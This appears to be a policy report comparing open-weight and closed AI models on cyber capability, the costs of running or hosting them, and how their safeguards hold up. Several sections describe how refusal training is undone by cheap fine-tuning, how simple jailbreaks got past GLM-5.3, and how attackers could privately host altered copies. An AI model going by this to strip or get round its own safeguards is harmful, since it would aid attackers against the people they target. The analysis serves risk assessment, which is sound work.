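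Epoch AI updated the figure in May 2026 with a slightly different method. For each day since January, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. To allow for noise, Epoch resampled its benchmark data many times and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months, so two of those months depend on what counts as a tie.

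Epoch's cyber index applies a modified version of the same method to about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, according to Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind on this index. The longer lag makes sense because open-weight models have been weak at building exploits. Mythos Preview was also about seven months ahead of the previous trend on the cyber index. A general index dilutes such a jump by averaging it with results in mathematics, science and other subjects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

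By contrast, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag on cyber than overall. It places GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from December 2025 overall, a lag of six months, and level with Opus 4.6 on cyber, a lag of four months. Cyber lags are therefore not always longer. Whether they are depends on which tests are included and which models lead at the time.

CAISI's method also shows what any single score leaves out. It borrows from item response theory, which exam boards use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and

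chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. In an evaluation CAISI published in May, DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The formula behind these scores assumes that two models with the same score are equally likely to solve any given task, so it can't represent a model like GLM-5.2, which matches Opus 4.6 on short tasks but falls behind on a long one.

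Sources disagree even on whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models from most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* puts the general gap at 3 to 5 months, down from 6 to 9. But the forum post *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Its most striking result is a difference between two kinds of benchmark.

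### Public and private benchmarks

Open-weight models were about 4 to 6 months behind closed models on the nine public benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?*, but 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders can't download.

Contamination or tuning to the test could explain this. Contamination happens when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data, so the model partly remembers solutions instead of working them out. Tuning to the test means that developers keep adjusting a model until its score on a well-known benchmark rises. Both can occur without any intent to cheat, because public questions circulate widely online and any developer wants to do well on the tests that customers read about.

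How far DeepSeek V4-Pro trails closed models depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model matched closed models about two months old. CAISI chose its own benchmarks, two of them not public, before seeing the results, and found the model about eight months behind. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and gives a lag of 2.2 months.

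CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show a similar contrast, in percentages:

| Benchmark | Access | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported software bugs) | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | Public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

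Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that its ability to work as an agent rivalled that of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The results on the science questions fit those descriptions, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

CAISI tested these closed models without the filters that their developers place around them, but with their refusal training intact. This makes the comparison more relevant to decisions about relaxing safeguards than a test of the public versions would be. The closed models scored higher on most of the benchmarks.

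Factors other than contamination could also explain the scores in the table. Three of the four benchmarks are public, and GLM-5.2 trails on two of those as well. All three models score above 90% on the science questions, so that test can show little difference between them. PortBench requires long, careful work, so GLM-5.2 may do badly on it for the same reason that it stalled at step 11. A fair test of contamination would compare public and private questions of the same type and difficulty, which these studies mostly don't do.

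Private benchmarks can favor closed models. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through third-party hosting services, where faulty settings can lower the scores unnoticed. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro on machines it rented and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published results. The forum post also notes that OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks the post uses, and that testing on two others sends their questions to closed developers' services. Any leak would raise the closed models' scores and make the lag look longer than it is.

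Tuning to tests probably explains part of the difference between public and private results, and Epoch AI considers it a plausible reason why its own four-month figure may be too low. But a White House memorandum in April 2026 went too far in saying that models trained by "distillation" (learning from a stronger model's outputs) only appear to match the original on select benchmarks. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always held, citing GLM-5.1's cybersecurity skills. GLM-5.3's results on Anthropic's internal exploit tasks support him, since Z.ai could hardly have tuned its model to tests that Anthropic keeps private.

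For an attacker, the private results are probably the better guide, because real targets have their own software and mistakes, and no published answers. The forum post also suggests, in what it calls speculation, that the gap is larger on real-world work than on any benchmark, because closed developers have more customers to learn from.

### Open-weight models improve after release

A test measures a model together with the prompts, tools and budget that the tester gave it. The same model can score higher with a better setup, sometimes with almost no extra effort. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that told GLM-5.2 how to lay out its answers to mathematics problems. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10% lower.

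Further training can raise hacking scores much more. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, three months after K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in how much further training it received. K3 had scored 33% on one hacking test. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, and Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this lowered the new model's score on the same test from 90.5% to 81%. Z.ai likewise says that GLM-5.3's cyber skills emerged during this later stage of training.

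K3's weights had been public since the end of July, so in principle anyone with enough computing power and expertise could have trained them further for hacking. But very few groups could repeat what Moonshot did to a model of nearly three trillion parameters. Many more people could write agent software that keeps notes on a long attack and prompts the model to continue when it stalls. If poor planning stopped GLM-5.2 at step 11, such software might get it further without any change to the weights.

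The lag that testers measure in an open-weight model's month of release can therefore shrink later. Better agent software helps closed models too, so the gap won't always narrow. Outsiders could also undo Moonshot's cut to K3.1 Pro's hacking skills by training the model further.

### The matching closed model is usually an old one

In nearly all of these results, the open-weight model matches a closed model that its developer has already replaced. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks in June, but Anthropic had already released Opus 4.7 and 4.8. If a claim of parity doesn't name the closed model and the date, readers can easily think the open-weight model has caught up with the newest closed one.

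The usual way of measuring lags makes this harder to see. *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes a backward-looking lag, which is the age of the newest closed model that today's best open-weight model can match, from a forward-looking lag, which is how long today's best closed model will keep its lead. DeepSeek's R1 matched several of the scores of OpenAI's o1-preview 4.3 months after o1-preview came out in September 2024, but nobody could have known that figure in September. The forum post's method doesn't count a closed model's jump ahead until an open-weight model has caught up, so the reported lag can stay short while the real gap is widening.

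Mythos Preview was a jump of that kind. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes AISI's results for an updated version in May. The updated version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 it finished a second simulated network that no model had completed before. Two months later, Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once. A developer deciding in May whether to loosen the safeguards on such a model could not have pointed to an open-weight model that performed as well in AISI's tests.

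The strongest recent claim of parity is for Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. In October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. By early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index. On the Progress Index, it had taken 93 days to reach the level of an earlier US model, one of the shortest lags in any of these comparisons.

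Even a 93-day lag lasts for much of the time that a closed model is its developer's best. Both indexes measure general ability, and Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, so the model's rank on either index is a poor guide to how much it would help someone break into a network.

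## Cost measurements: hardware, hosting and agent software

Testers supply their own computers and budgets, so a benchmark score doesn't reflect what every attacker has to pay to run the model. An attacker can buy or rent processors to run a large open-weight model, or pay a company that already hosts a copy. Buying processors for the largest models can cost close to a million dollars, while a long attack through a host can cost less than $50.

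### How much memory a 2.8-trillion-parameter model needs

Kimi K3 is among the largest open-weight models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* puts it at 2.8 trillion parameters. K3.1 Pro has the same number, according to its Hugging Face page, so the calculations below apply to both.

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit in the memory of the processors doing the calculations. These are usually GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. A common one, NVIDIA's H100, has 80 gigabytes of memory. If each parameter takes 4 bits, or half a byte, then

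2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 gigabytes

1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5, so at least 18 H100s

At 8 bits each, the weights take 2,800 gigabytes and need 35 H100s.

Moonshot released K3's weights at 4 bits, except for several parts of the model that SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists as kept at higher precision. Each group of 32 compressed weights also needs a shared scaling number. These additions bring the download to 1.56 terabytes, as the Taiwanese outlet TechNews reported in July, which is enough to fill the memory of 20 H100s. The model also needs working memory for the text it is handling, and a long attack produces a lot of text. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so the practical minimum is three servers. Their 24 H100s have 1,920 gigabytes of memory, which leaves about 360 gigabytes for working memory.

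K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its many sections, or "experts". According to Moonshot's model card, K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, or about 104 billion parameters. It therefore does much less calculation than its size suggests, but this doesn't save memory, because the next token may need different experts.

Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors, according to SemiAnalysis. That advice is presumably for companies serving many customers at once. A single attacker could use fewer and wait longer for answers.

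### Renting or buying the machines

H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to an index of actual transactions in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. At those rates, 24 H100s cost about $66 to $85 an hour, or $47,000 to $61,000 for a 30-day month. Large cloud companies charge more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's price for a reserved block of eight as $47.757 an hour, so three blocks cost about $143 an hour.

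Newer processors have more memory, so K3 needs fewer of them. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 gigabytes, so one server with eight of them can hold the whole model. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a B300 rental price of $10.85 an hour in late November. At that price, the server would cost about $87 an hour, close to the cost of 24 H100s. Renting the 64 processors that Moonshot recommends would cost $694 an hour if they were B300s.

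A server with eight H100s sells for $250,000 to $320,000, according to IntuitionLabs, so three cost $750,000 to $960,000. Renting the same 24 processors at $2.74 an hour each would cost that much after 16 to 20 months of continuous use, and a buyer would also pay for electricity. Buying therefore makes sense mainly for a group that plans to use the model for years or wants no other company to have access to its machines.

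Most attackers don't need to rent hardware for a month. A weekend on 24 H100s costs about $3,200, which is a lot for a teenager but not for a criminal gang. Finding the machines may be harder than paying for them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster to buying drugs. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices from 75 providers and finds that the median hourly price for the newest processors rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026.

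The skill required is harder to put a cost on. K3.1 Pro's page on Hugging Face shows how to install a free program called vLLM and start the model with one short command, but the command only works on suitable hardware. Spreading hundreds of experts over three servers also differs from running a small model on one. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) says that deciding where each expert goes and when it runs takes specialised software. Free programs do much of this, but someone still has to configure them, and at $66 an hour, two days of failed attempts cost about another $3,200.

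No closed model has reason to refuse an ordinary request for help setting up a server, so a persistent amateur could also use a well-guarded closed model to get an unguarded open-weight one running. The two models are mildly complementary in this way, and refusals can do little to prevent it.

### Models that fit on one machine

Smaller models avoid most of these costs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion parameters, which take roughly 60 gigabytes at 4 bits. It fits on a single H100, which costs $2.74 an hour, or $66 a day. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, includes versions for hardware ranging from laptops to servers with several GPUs.

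How much capability an attacker gives up depends on the task. SemiAnalysis compares K3 with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has roughly 500 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, Nemotron's weights take up about 250 gigabytes, so it fits easily on one server with eight H100s, which costs about $22 an hour.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 93.5 | 87.0 |
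| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 74.7 | 65.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (jobs done by typing commands) | 88.3 | 56.4 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 3.1 |

Each company tested its own model with its own setup, and the models differ in more than size, so only the large gaps are meaningful. The smaller model scores slightly lower than the larger one on science questions but much lower on command-line work, which is closer to hacking. An attacker who wants explanations may therefore be content with a model that runs on one machine, but one who wants the model to carry out a network attack gives up much more by choosing it.

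The biology result for gpt-oss-120b suggests the same thing, since the model fits on one processor and nearly matched OpenAI's best closed model of August 2025. Closed models have improved a lot since then, but downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b are still as useful as they were then.

### Paying someone else to host the model

Hosting companies run the hardware and charge customers per token. Moonshot sells access to K3, and other companies also host it. NVIDIA, for example, offers K3 as a trial service under its own terms.

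In its July study of hacking, AISI compared the cost of using open-weight and closed models, both for a full run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network and per task for the shorter tasks.

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100-million-token attack run | Claude Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 | 1.8 |
| 100-million-token attack run | Claude Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | 71 |
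| Each short task solved | Claude Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Each short task solved | Claude Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | 45 |

These are the prices that the developers advertise for their own services. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so its actual bills may have differed. The figures for short tasks cover only those that both models in the pair solved every time, so they leave out money wasted on tasks the open-weight model failed. V4-Pro's cost advantage also drops from 71 times per run to 45 times per solved task, probably because it used more tokens than Opus 4.5 to reach the same answer.

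A hundred million tokens sounds like far more than $46 worth of work. The price is low because agent software sends the whole history of the attack back to the model at every step, and hosts charge much less for text that they have just processed. Moonshot's launch prices for K3 were $3 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 per million for repeated input and $15 per million for output. Suppose that 95 million of the tokens in a run are repeated input, 4 million are new input and 1 million are output. Then

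95 × $0.30 + 4 × $3 + 1 × $15 = $55.50

That split is invented, but under it a complete run costs less than the $66 that 24 H100s cost for an hour. A host can charge so little because many customers share the same machines. Someone renting machines privately also pays for their idle time, though an attacker who kept them busy with many attacks at once would close much of this gap.

The cost of a completed attack also depends on how often the model succeeds. K3 finished AISI's 32-step attack in 1 of 10 runs, so at $55.50 a run, each completed attack would cost an average of $555. A closed model that finishes 6 runs in 10 would be cheaper per completed attack if each run cost less than $333, six times the cost of a K3 run. On a real network, K3's nine failed runs might also alert the target.

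In its October Firefox study, Epoch AI measured the cost of something closer to a real attack. GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits used flaws that Mozilla had fixed in its published code, but the fixes had not yet reached users. That price would stop most novices from trying this for fun, but it is a small expense for anyone who expects to make money from the result.

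Hosted prices also vary widely among Chinese models. A million tokens of input and a million of output cost $12 on K3.1 Pro, a third less than on K3. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) notes that this is still 16 times the off-peak price of DeepSeek's and MiniMax's latest Flash models. A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low price per job, and the article reports complaints that a single 3D-modelling task used up a customer's whole allowance.

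Using hosted models is getting cheaper relative to renting GPUs. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price of paid model use fell 39% in a month, while GPU rents rose. The average is weighted by use, so some of that fall may come from customers moving to cheaper models.

The difference between $46 and $85 hardly matters for one attack, but it adds up when an attacker has many targets. A thousand full runs would cost $85,000 on Opus 4.6, $46,000 on GLM-5.2 and $1,190 on V4-Pro. Criminals who expect to earn a little from each of many victims would care about these savings, as long as the cheaper model succeeds often enough. A state agency with one valuable target would use the most reliable model it could get.

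### Compression and differences between hosts

An attacker's copy of a model may perform worse than the copy testers scored. One possible cause is compression, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory.

Running K3 at 4 bits loses nothing compared with the released model, because the weights that people download are already in that form. Moonshot used 4-bit weights during the later stages of training, so the model learned to work with them.

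Developers of other models often compress them after training, and scores may drop only slightly. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a large Korean model on eleven tasks. The average score was 78.95 at 8 bits and 78.19 at 4 bits, and the biggest drops were about 2.5 points, on two arithmetic tests. The 4-bit version needs 276 gigabytes less memory, or about 57% of what the 8-bit version needs, which implies roughly 365 gigabytes at 4 bits and 640 at 8 bits. The 8-bit version would fill the memory of a server with eight H100s, while the 4-bit version would leave plenty of room for working memory.

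Careless compression lowers accuracy more. The K2-Horizon team found that storing only the experts at 8 bits matched the 16-bit original on the average of three tests. Compressing the rest of the model saved just 6 more gigabytes and lowered accuracy. Converting experts to 4 bits also requires sample text to set the right range of values for each one, and a rarely used expert may process too little of it. Compression can then cut off that expert's largest values. If some of those experts matter for an unusual skill, such as reverse-engineering malware, that skill might get worse while the average score barely changes. This is speculation, but it is a reason to test a compressed model on the task in question.

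These comparisons rely mostly on short tasks, so they may understate how much compression harms performance on long ones, where small losses can compound. If compression reduced a model's success rate per step from 99% to 98%, its chance of finishing a 32-step attack without retries would fall from 72% to 52%. This is only an illustration, because a 1% drop in a benchmark average doesn't necessarily mean a 1% drop at every step.

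Hosts can introduce errors of their own. When Moonshot launched K3, it said it was working with hosting companies to align technical details, and it publishes the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a tool for checking other companies' copies of its models. K3 has an unusual requirement that makes mistakes likely. Moonshot trained it to receive its own earlier reasoning with each new request, and instructs users in the model card to send that reasoning back unchanged. If a host or agent program removes the reasoning, K3 has less information to use, and the user may notice only that the model seems slightly less capable.

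No one seems to have publicly measured how much a badly configured copy of a model changes an attacker's chances. Novices are the most exposed, since they tend to use whichever copy is cheapest and can't tell a badly configured model from a weak one. A skilled group can run a few known tasks and change hosts if the results look wrong. Closed models have fewer hosts, and their developers have more control over the setup, so on this point the closed model is more useful to attackers.

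### Agent software

Developers of closed models sell ready-made agent software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, that lets a model read files, run commands and keep working for hours with little setup. If open-weight models had nothing like it, equal benchmark scores would overstate how useful those models are to someone who can't build their own.

Agent software is available for Moonshot's K3. Moonshot offers Kimi Code, and free programs such as mini-SWE-agent work with many models. Moonshot's service also accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so people can connect K3 to software built for closed models. Moonshot ran K3 inside Claude Code for several of its tests.

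In those tests, changes to the agent software moved K3's scores by less than one point. On DeepSWE, a set of software-engineering tasks, K3 scored 67.5% with Kimi Code and 67.3% with mini-SWE-agent. On Moonshot's own Kimi Code Bench 2.0, it scored 72.9% with Kimi Code and 73.7% with Claude Code, a rival's product. On a web-research test, changing how K3 handled a long history raised its score from 90.4% to 91.2%.

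Changing the model inside the same software makes a bigger difference. Moonshot ran four models in Claude Code on these tests:

| Model in Claude Code | Kimi Code Bench 2.0 | OfficeQA Pro (questions about large document sets) | SpreadsheetBench 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 76.9 | 69.9 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 71.7 | 63.9 | 31.6 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 73.7 | 63.3 | 34.8 |
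| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 64.2 | 41.4 | 28.1 |

K3 matches or beats Opus 4.8 on most of these, and GLM-5.2 trails by up to 28 points. Fable 5's score on Kimi Code Bench is probably too low, since 13 of the 80 tasks triggered a fallback and the model refused another. The results are Moonshot's own, and it created one of the tests. Still, Moonshot had reason to show Kimi Code beating Claude Code, yet it published a result in which Kimi Code did not.

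Having tools matters much more than which program supplies them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, tools raised K3's score from 43.5% to 56.0% and Opus 4.8's from 49.8% to 57.9%. This narrowed Opus 4.8's lead from 6.3 points to 1.9, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led K3 by 1 point without tools and by 2 with them.

This evidence all comes from coding, office work and exam questions. A long attack may depend more on the agent software, because it has to keep track of stolen passwords and retry after failures. The most direct test would be to run GLM-5.2 on AISI's simulated network with several agents and check whether it gets past step 11 with any of them.

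Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) raises the possibility that closed developers will pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from users. The improvement would be in the closed model's weights, so an attacker who ran the same agent software with an open-weight model wouldn't get it.

For now, ready-made agents seem to give closed models only a small advantage, mostly among novice attackers. A closed product works after a login, while connecting Claude Code to K3 requires getting an API key from a hosting provider and changing a few settings. A persistent amateur can do that in an hour by following a guide, and skilled groups often write their own agents.

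### Who can afford each route

| Route for a model the size of K3 | Money | Skill | Who can see the use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own hardware | $750,000 or more, plus electricity | A team that can install and run several linked servers | The seller knows who bought the machines, but nobody else sees the requests |
| Rented processors | About $66 to $143 an hour | The same software skills, without the physical work | The cloud company knows the customer and the payment, but doesn't normally read the requests |
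| Hosted service | Tens of dollars for a long attack run | Opening an account and connecting an agent | The host can read every request |

Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most misuse of the largest models, and say that repurposing a model for harm takes less effort where deployment is cheap. The table supports their argument for people who buy hardware and partly for people who rent it, but not for people who use a host, because the host has already paid for the machines and hired the engineers.

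Even an attacker with a modest budget can run a model privately, given enough technical skill. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, cited earlier for the gpt-oss-120b result, rates attackers' money and infrastructure separately from their technical skill. One capable engineer with $3,200 can run K3 unobserved for a weekend, while a rich group with no engineers would probably have to use a host.

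Tse and colleagues make a stronger case about altering a model. An ordinary host offers the model as released, including any refusals. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, but with a stricter model an attacker would need an altered copy and somewhere to run it. Keeping an altered K3 online costs at least $47,000 a month in H100 rent, so hobbyists are unlikely to host one for free. A criminal business could cover that rent with a thousand customers paying $50 a month, and those customers would need no other money or skill.

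Cost therefore does little to keep novices away from large open-weight models, and it adds little to the value of a closed model's safeguards against them. Money does buy privacy. A novice who can't afford it has to let a company see their requests, whether the model is open-weight or closed, and protection against misuse then depends on whether that company checks them.

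## Safeguard tests: how much effort it takes to get harmful help

A company that hosts an open-weight model decides which of the developer's safeguards to run. In August 2026, Z.ai judged its new GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai had added systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is in the weights that people download.

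### Why filters stay behind and refusals can be undone

A filter is a separate program, often a small AI model, that checks each request or answer and can block it. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own machines can leave the filter out. A host can add one, and The Next Web reports that Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. But a host that makes its money from attackers has no reason to use a filter. Account bans don't work either, because a person running a downloaded model has no account for the developer to close.

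Refusal training is retained in a model's released weights, but fine-tuning can undo it because refusal training mostly changes how the model responds, not what it knows. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make removing them laborious. People have already undone refusal training in thousands of open-weight text models.

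*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200, enough to rent one H100 for roughly 440 hours at October's price. That is a lot for one novice, but everyone can use the same altered copy. Split among the 1,000 novices in the earlier example, the cost is $1.20 each.

Many attackers wouldn't need an altered copy. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple methods got past the released model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same methods never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. Their test is good evidence that getting harmful help from GLM-5.3 takes little effort, but weaker evidence of how much effort it takes with Claude, because an expert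 would also try more advanced methods.

### What open-weight models refuse

Safeguards similarly barely affected AISI's July hacking tests of the models before GLM-5.3. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, mainly in reverse engineering, but AISI needed only a little extra effort to get it to comply.

In the SaferAI test described at the start, GLM-5.2 refused nothing, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused too often for SaferAI to finish the hacking benchmark. The Next Web quoted SaferAI's Henry Papadatos as saying, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

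It would be wrong to conclude that GLM-5.2 has no safeguards. CAISI ran its own tests, and the results depended on what it asked for:

| Test of GLM-5.2 | What testers asked for | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI, malicious cyber requests | 30 single requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose | Refused most |
| CAISI, exploit building | 10 long tasks, each with up to 300 turns | Refused none |
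| CAISI, biology | Sensitive questions | Answered less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than US models |
| SaferAI, cyber and biology | Offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks | Refused none |

GLM-5.2 seems to refuse openly malicious requests but comply when the same work could be for a defender. Such refusals would stop some careless novices, but they would do little to prevent the model from helping with the long technical tasks that matter most to a serious attacker.

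CAISI also tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on GLM-5.2, and even the most effective one often made the answers less detailed. Anthropic tested a different model, GLM-5.3, in a different way, so its seemingly much worse results don't show that Z.ai's safeguards got worse. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 without added filters, as someone using their own machines would. It didn't test an altered copy, so it treats its figures as a minimum.

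### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If attackers can remove refusals, a developer deciding whether to release weights needs to know what the model could then do for an attacker. OpenAI studied this in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, researchers simulated an attacker by training gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They then compared it with other models.

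Even after that training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" in both domains, and "High" is the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have increased the biological capabilities available to everyone, but not by much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

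The design was sensible because it measured what a capable adversary could get out of the weights and didn't rely on refusals. But the comparison with o3 is now out of date. CAISI rates GLM-5.2 equal overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so a new open-weight model can be well past o3 before anyone gives it extra training.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had strengthened the safeguards on newer closed models because their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. Staying below o3 was reassuring because o3 itself was below the worrying level. That reasoning does not apply to an open-weight model that stays just below one of these newer models.

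The result of a worst-case test also depends on how much extra training the tester pays for. Further training nearly tripled Kimi K3's hacking score before Moonshot removed any cyberattack material, so a tester who gave K3 only a little extra training might have badly underestimated its hacking ability.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by removing it from the training data. This safeguard remains in place when the weights are released. To undo refusal training, an attacker only has to get the model to use what it has already learned. If the model never learned a subject, the attacker would have to train it on that subject, which takes good material, computing power and some expertise.

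Developers have also tried "unlearning", which means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed the unlearning. They report that filtering such knowledge out of the training data beforehand seems more robust.

The best results are in biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites studies in which filtering training data substantially reduced what models knew about topics relevant to biological weapons. One of the filters used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

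Filtering training data doesn't always work. OpenAI tried one version on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes it hard to tell why one attempt succeeded and another failed. Filtering seems to work better on whole areas of science or engineering than on narrow topics or simple behaviours such as writing abusive text. It's also unclear how much of the missing knowledge a model can work out from the harmless documents that remain.

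Hacking knowledge is harder to remove from a model than biology knowledge. A developer could remove a lot of virology and still sell a good coding assistant, but a model needs to know how software breaks to write it well and defend it. The same paper lists this as an open question.

Moonshot removed cyber-related data from K3.1 Pro's training material and from the practice tasks on which the model learned by trial and error, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters reporting. The table lists the scores Constantin reported from Moonshot's own hacking test and adds what they might mean for a longer attack.

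| Version | Score on the hacking test | Chance of completing five such tasks in a row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33% | 0.4% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% | 35% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 61% |

The last column is only an illustration. It treats the score as the chance of completing each task and assumes the tasks are independent. On those assumptions, removing the data makes a long attack much less likely to succeed, but the released model is still far more useful than K3. Further training had raised the score by 57.5 points, and removing the data lowered it by 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain.

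Nobody seems to have shown how long this reduction would last against someone trying to reverse it. The biology results may be a poor guide because they come from filtering data before a model's initial training, when it learns most of what it knows. K3.1 Pro shares K3's base, so it probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. In that case, Moonshot mostly held back extra practice. The few teams able to retrain a model of this size could supply that practice with their own hacking tasks, and everyone else would have to wait for one of them to share the retrained model.

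Moonshot says it wants to avoid releasing weights that would advance the absolute frontier of cyber capabilities. This is a version of the marginal-risk argument that uses the best existing models as the baseline. If those include closed models that most attackers can't use freely, an open-weight model could meet Moonshot's standard and still give those attackers much more help than they had before.

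### How closed models stop requests

Developers of closed models layer filters, refusals and monitoring so that one can catch what another misses, which Bengio and colleagues call defence-in-depth. If each of three layers missed 10% of harmful requests and the misses were independent, only 0.1% would get past all three. In practice, the misses overlap, because a request worded innocently enough to get past one filter will often get past the next.

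*CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models respond to safe and harmful hacking requests, recorded 5,614 refusals from closed models. Of these, 5,586 (99.5%) came from the developer's filters or an automatic switch to a different model. The other 28 came from the models themselves.

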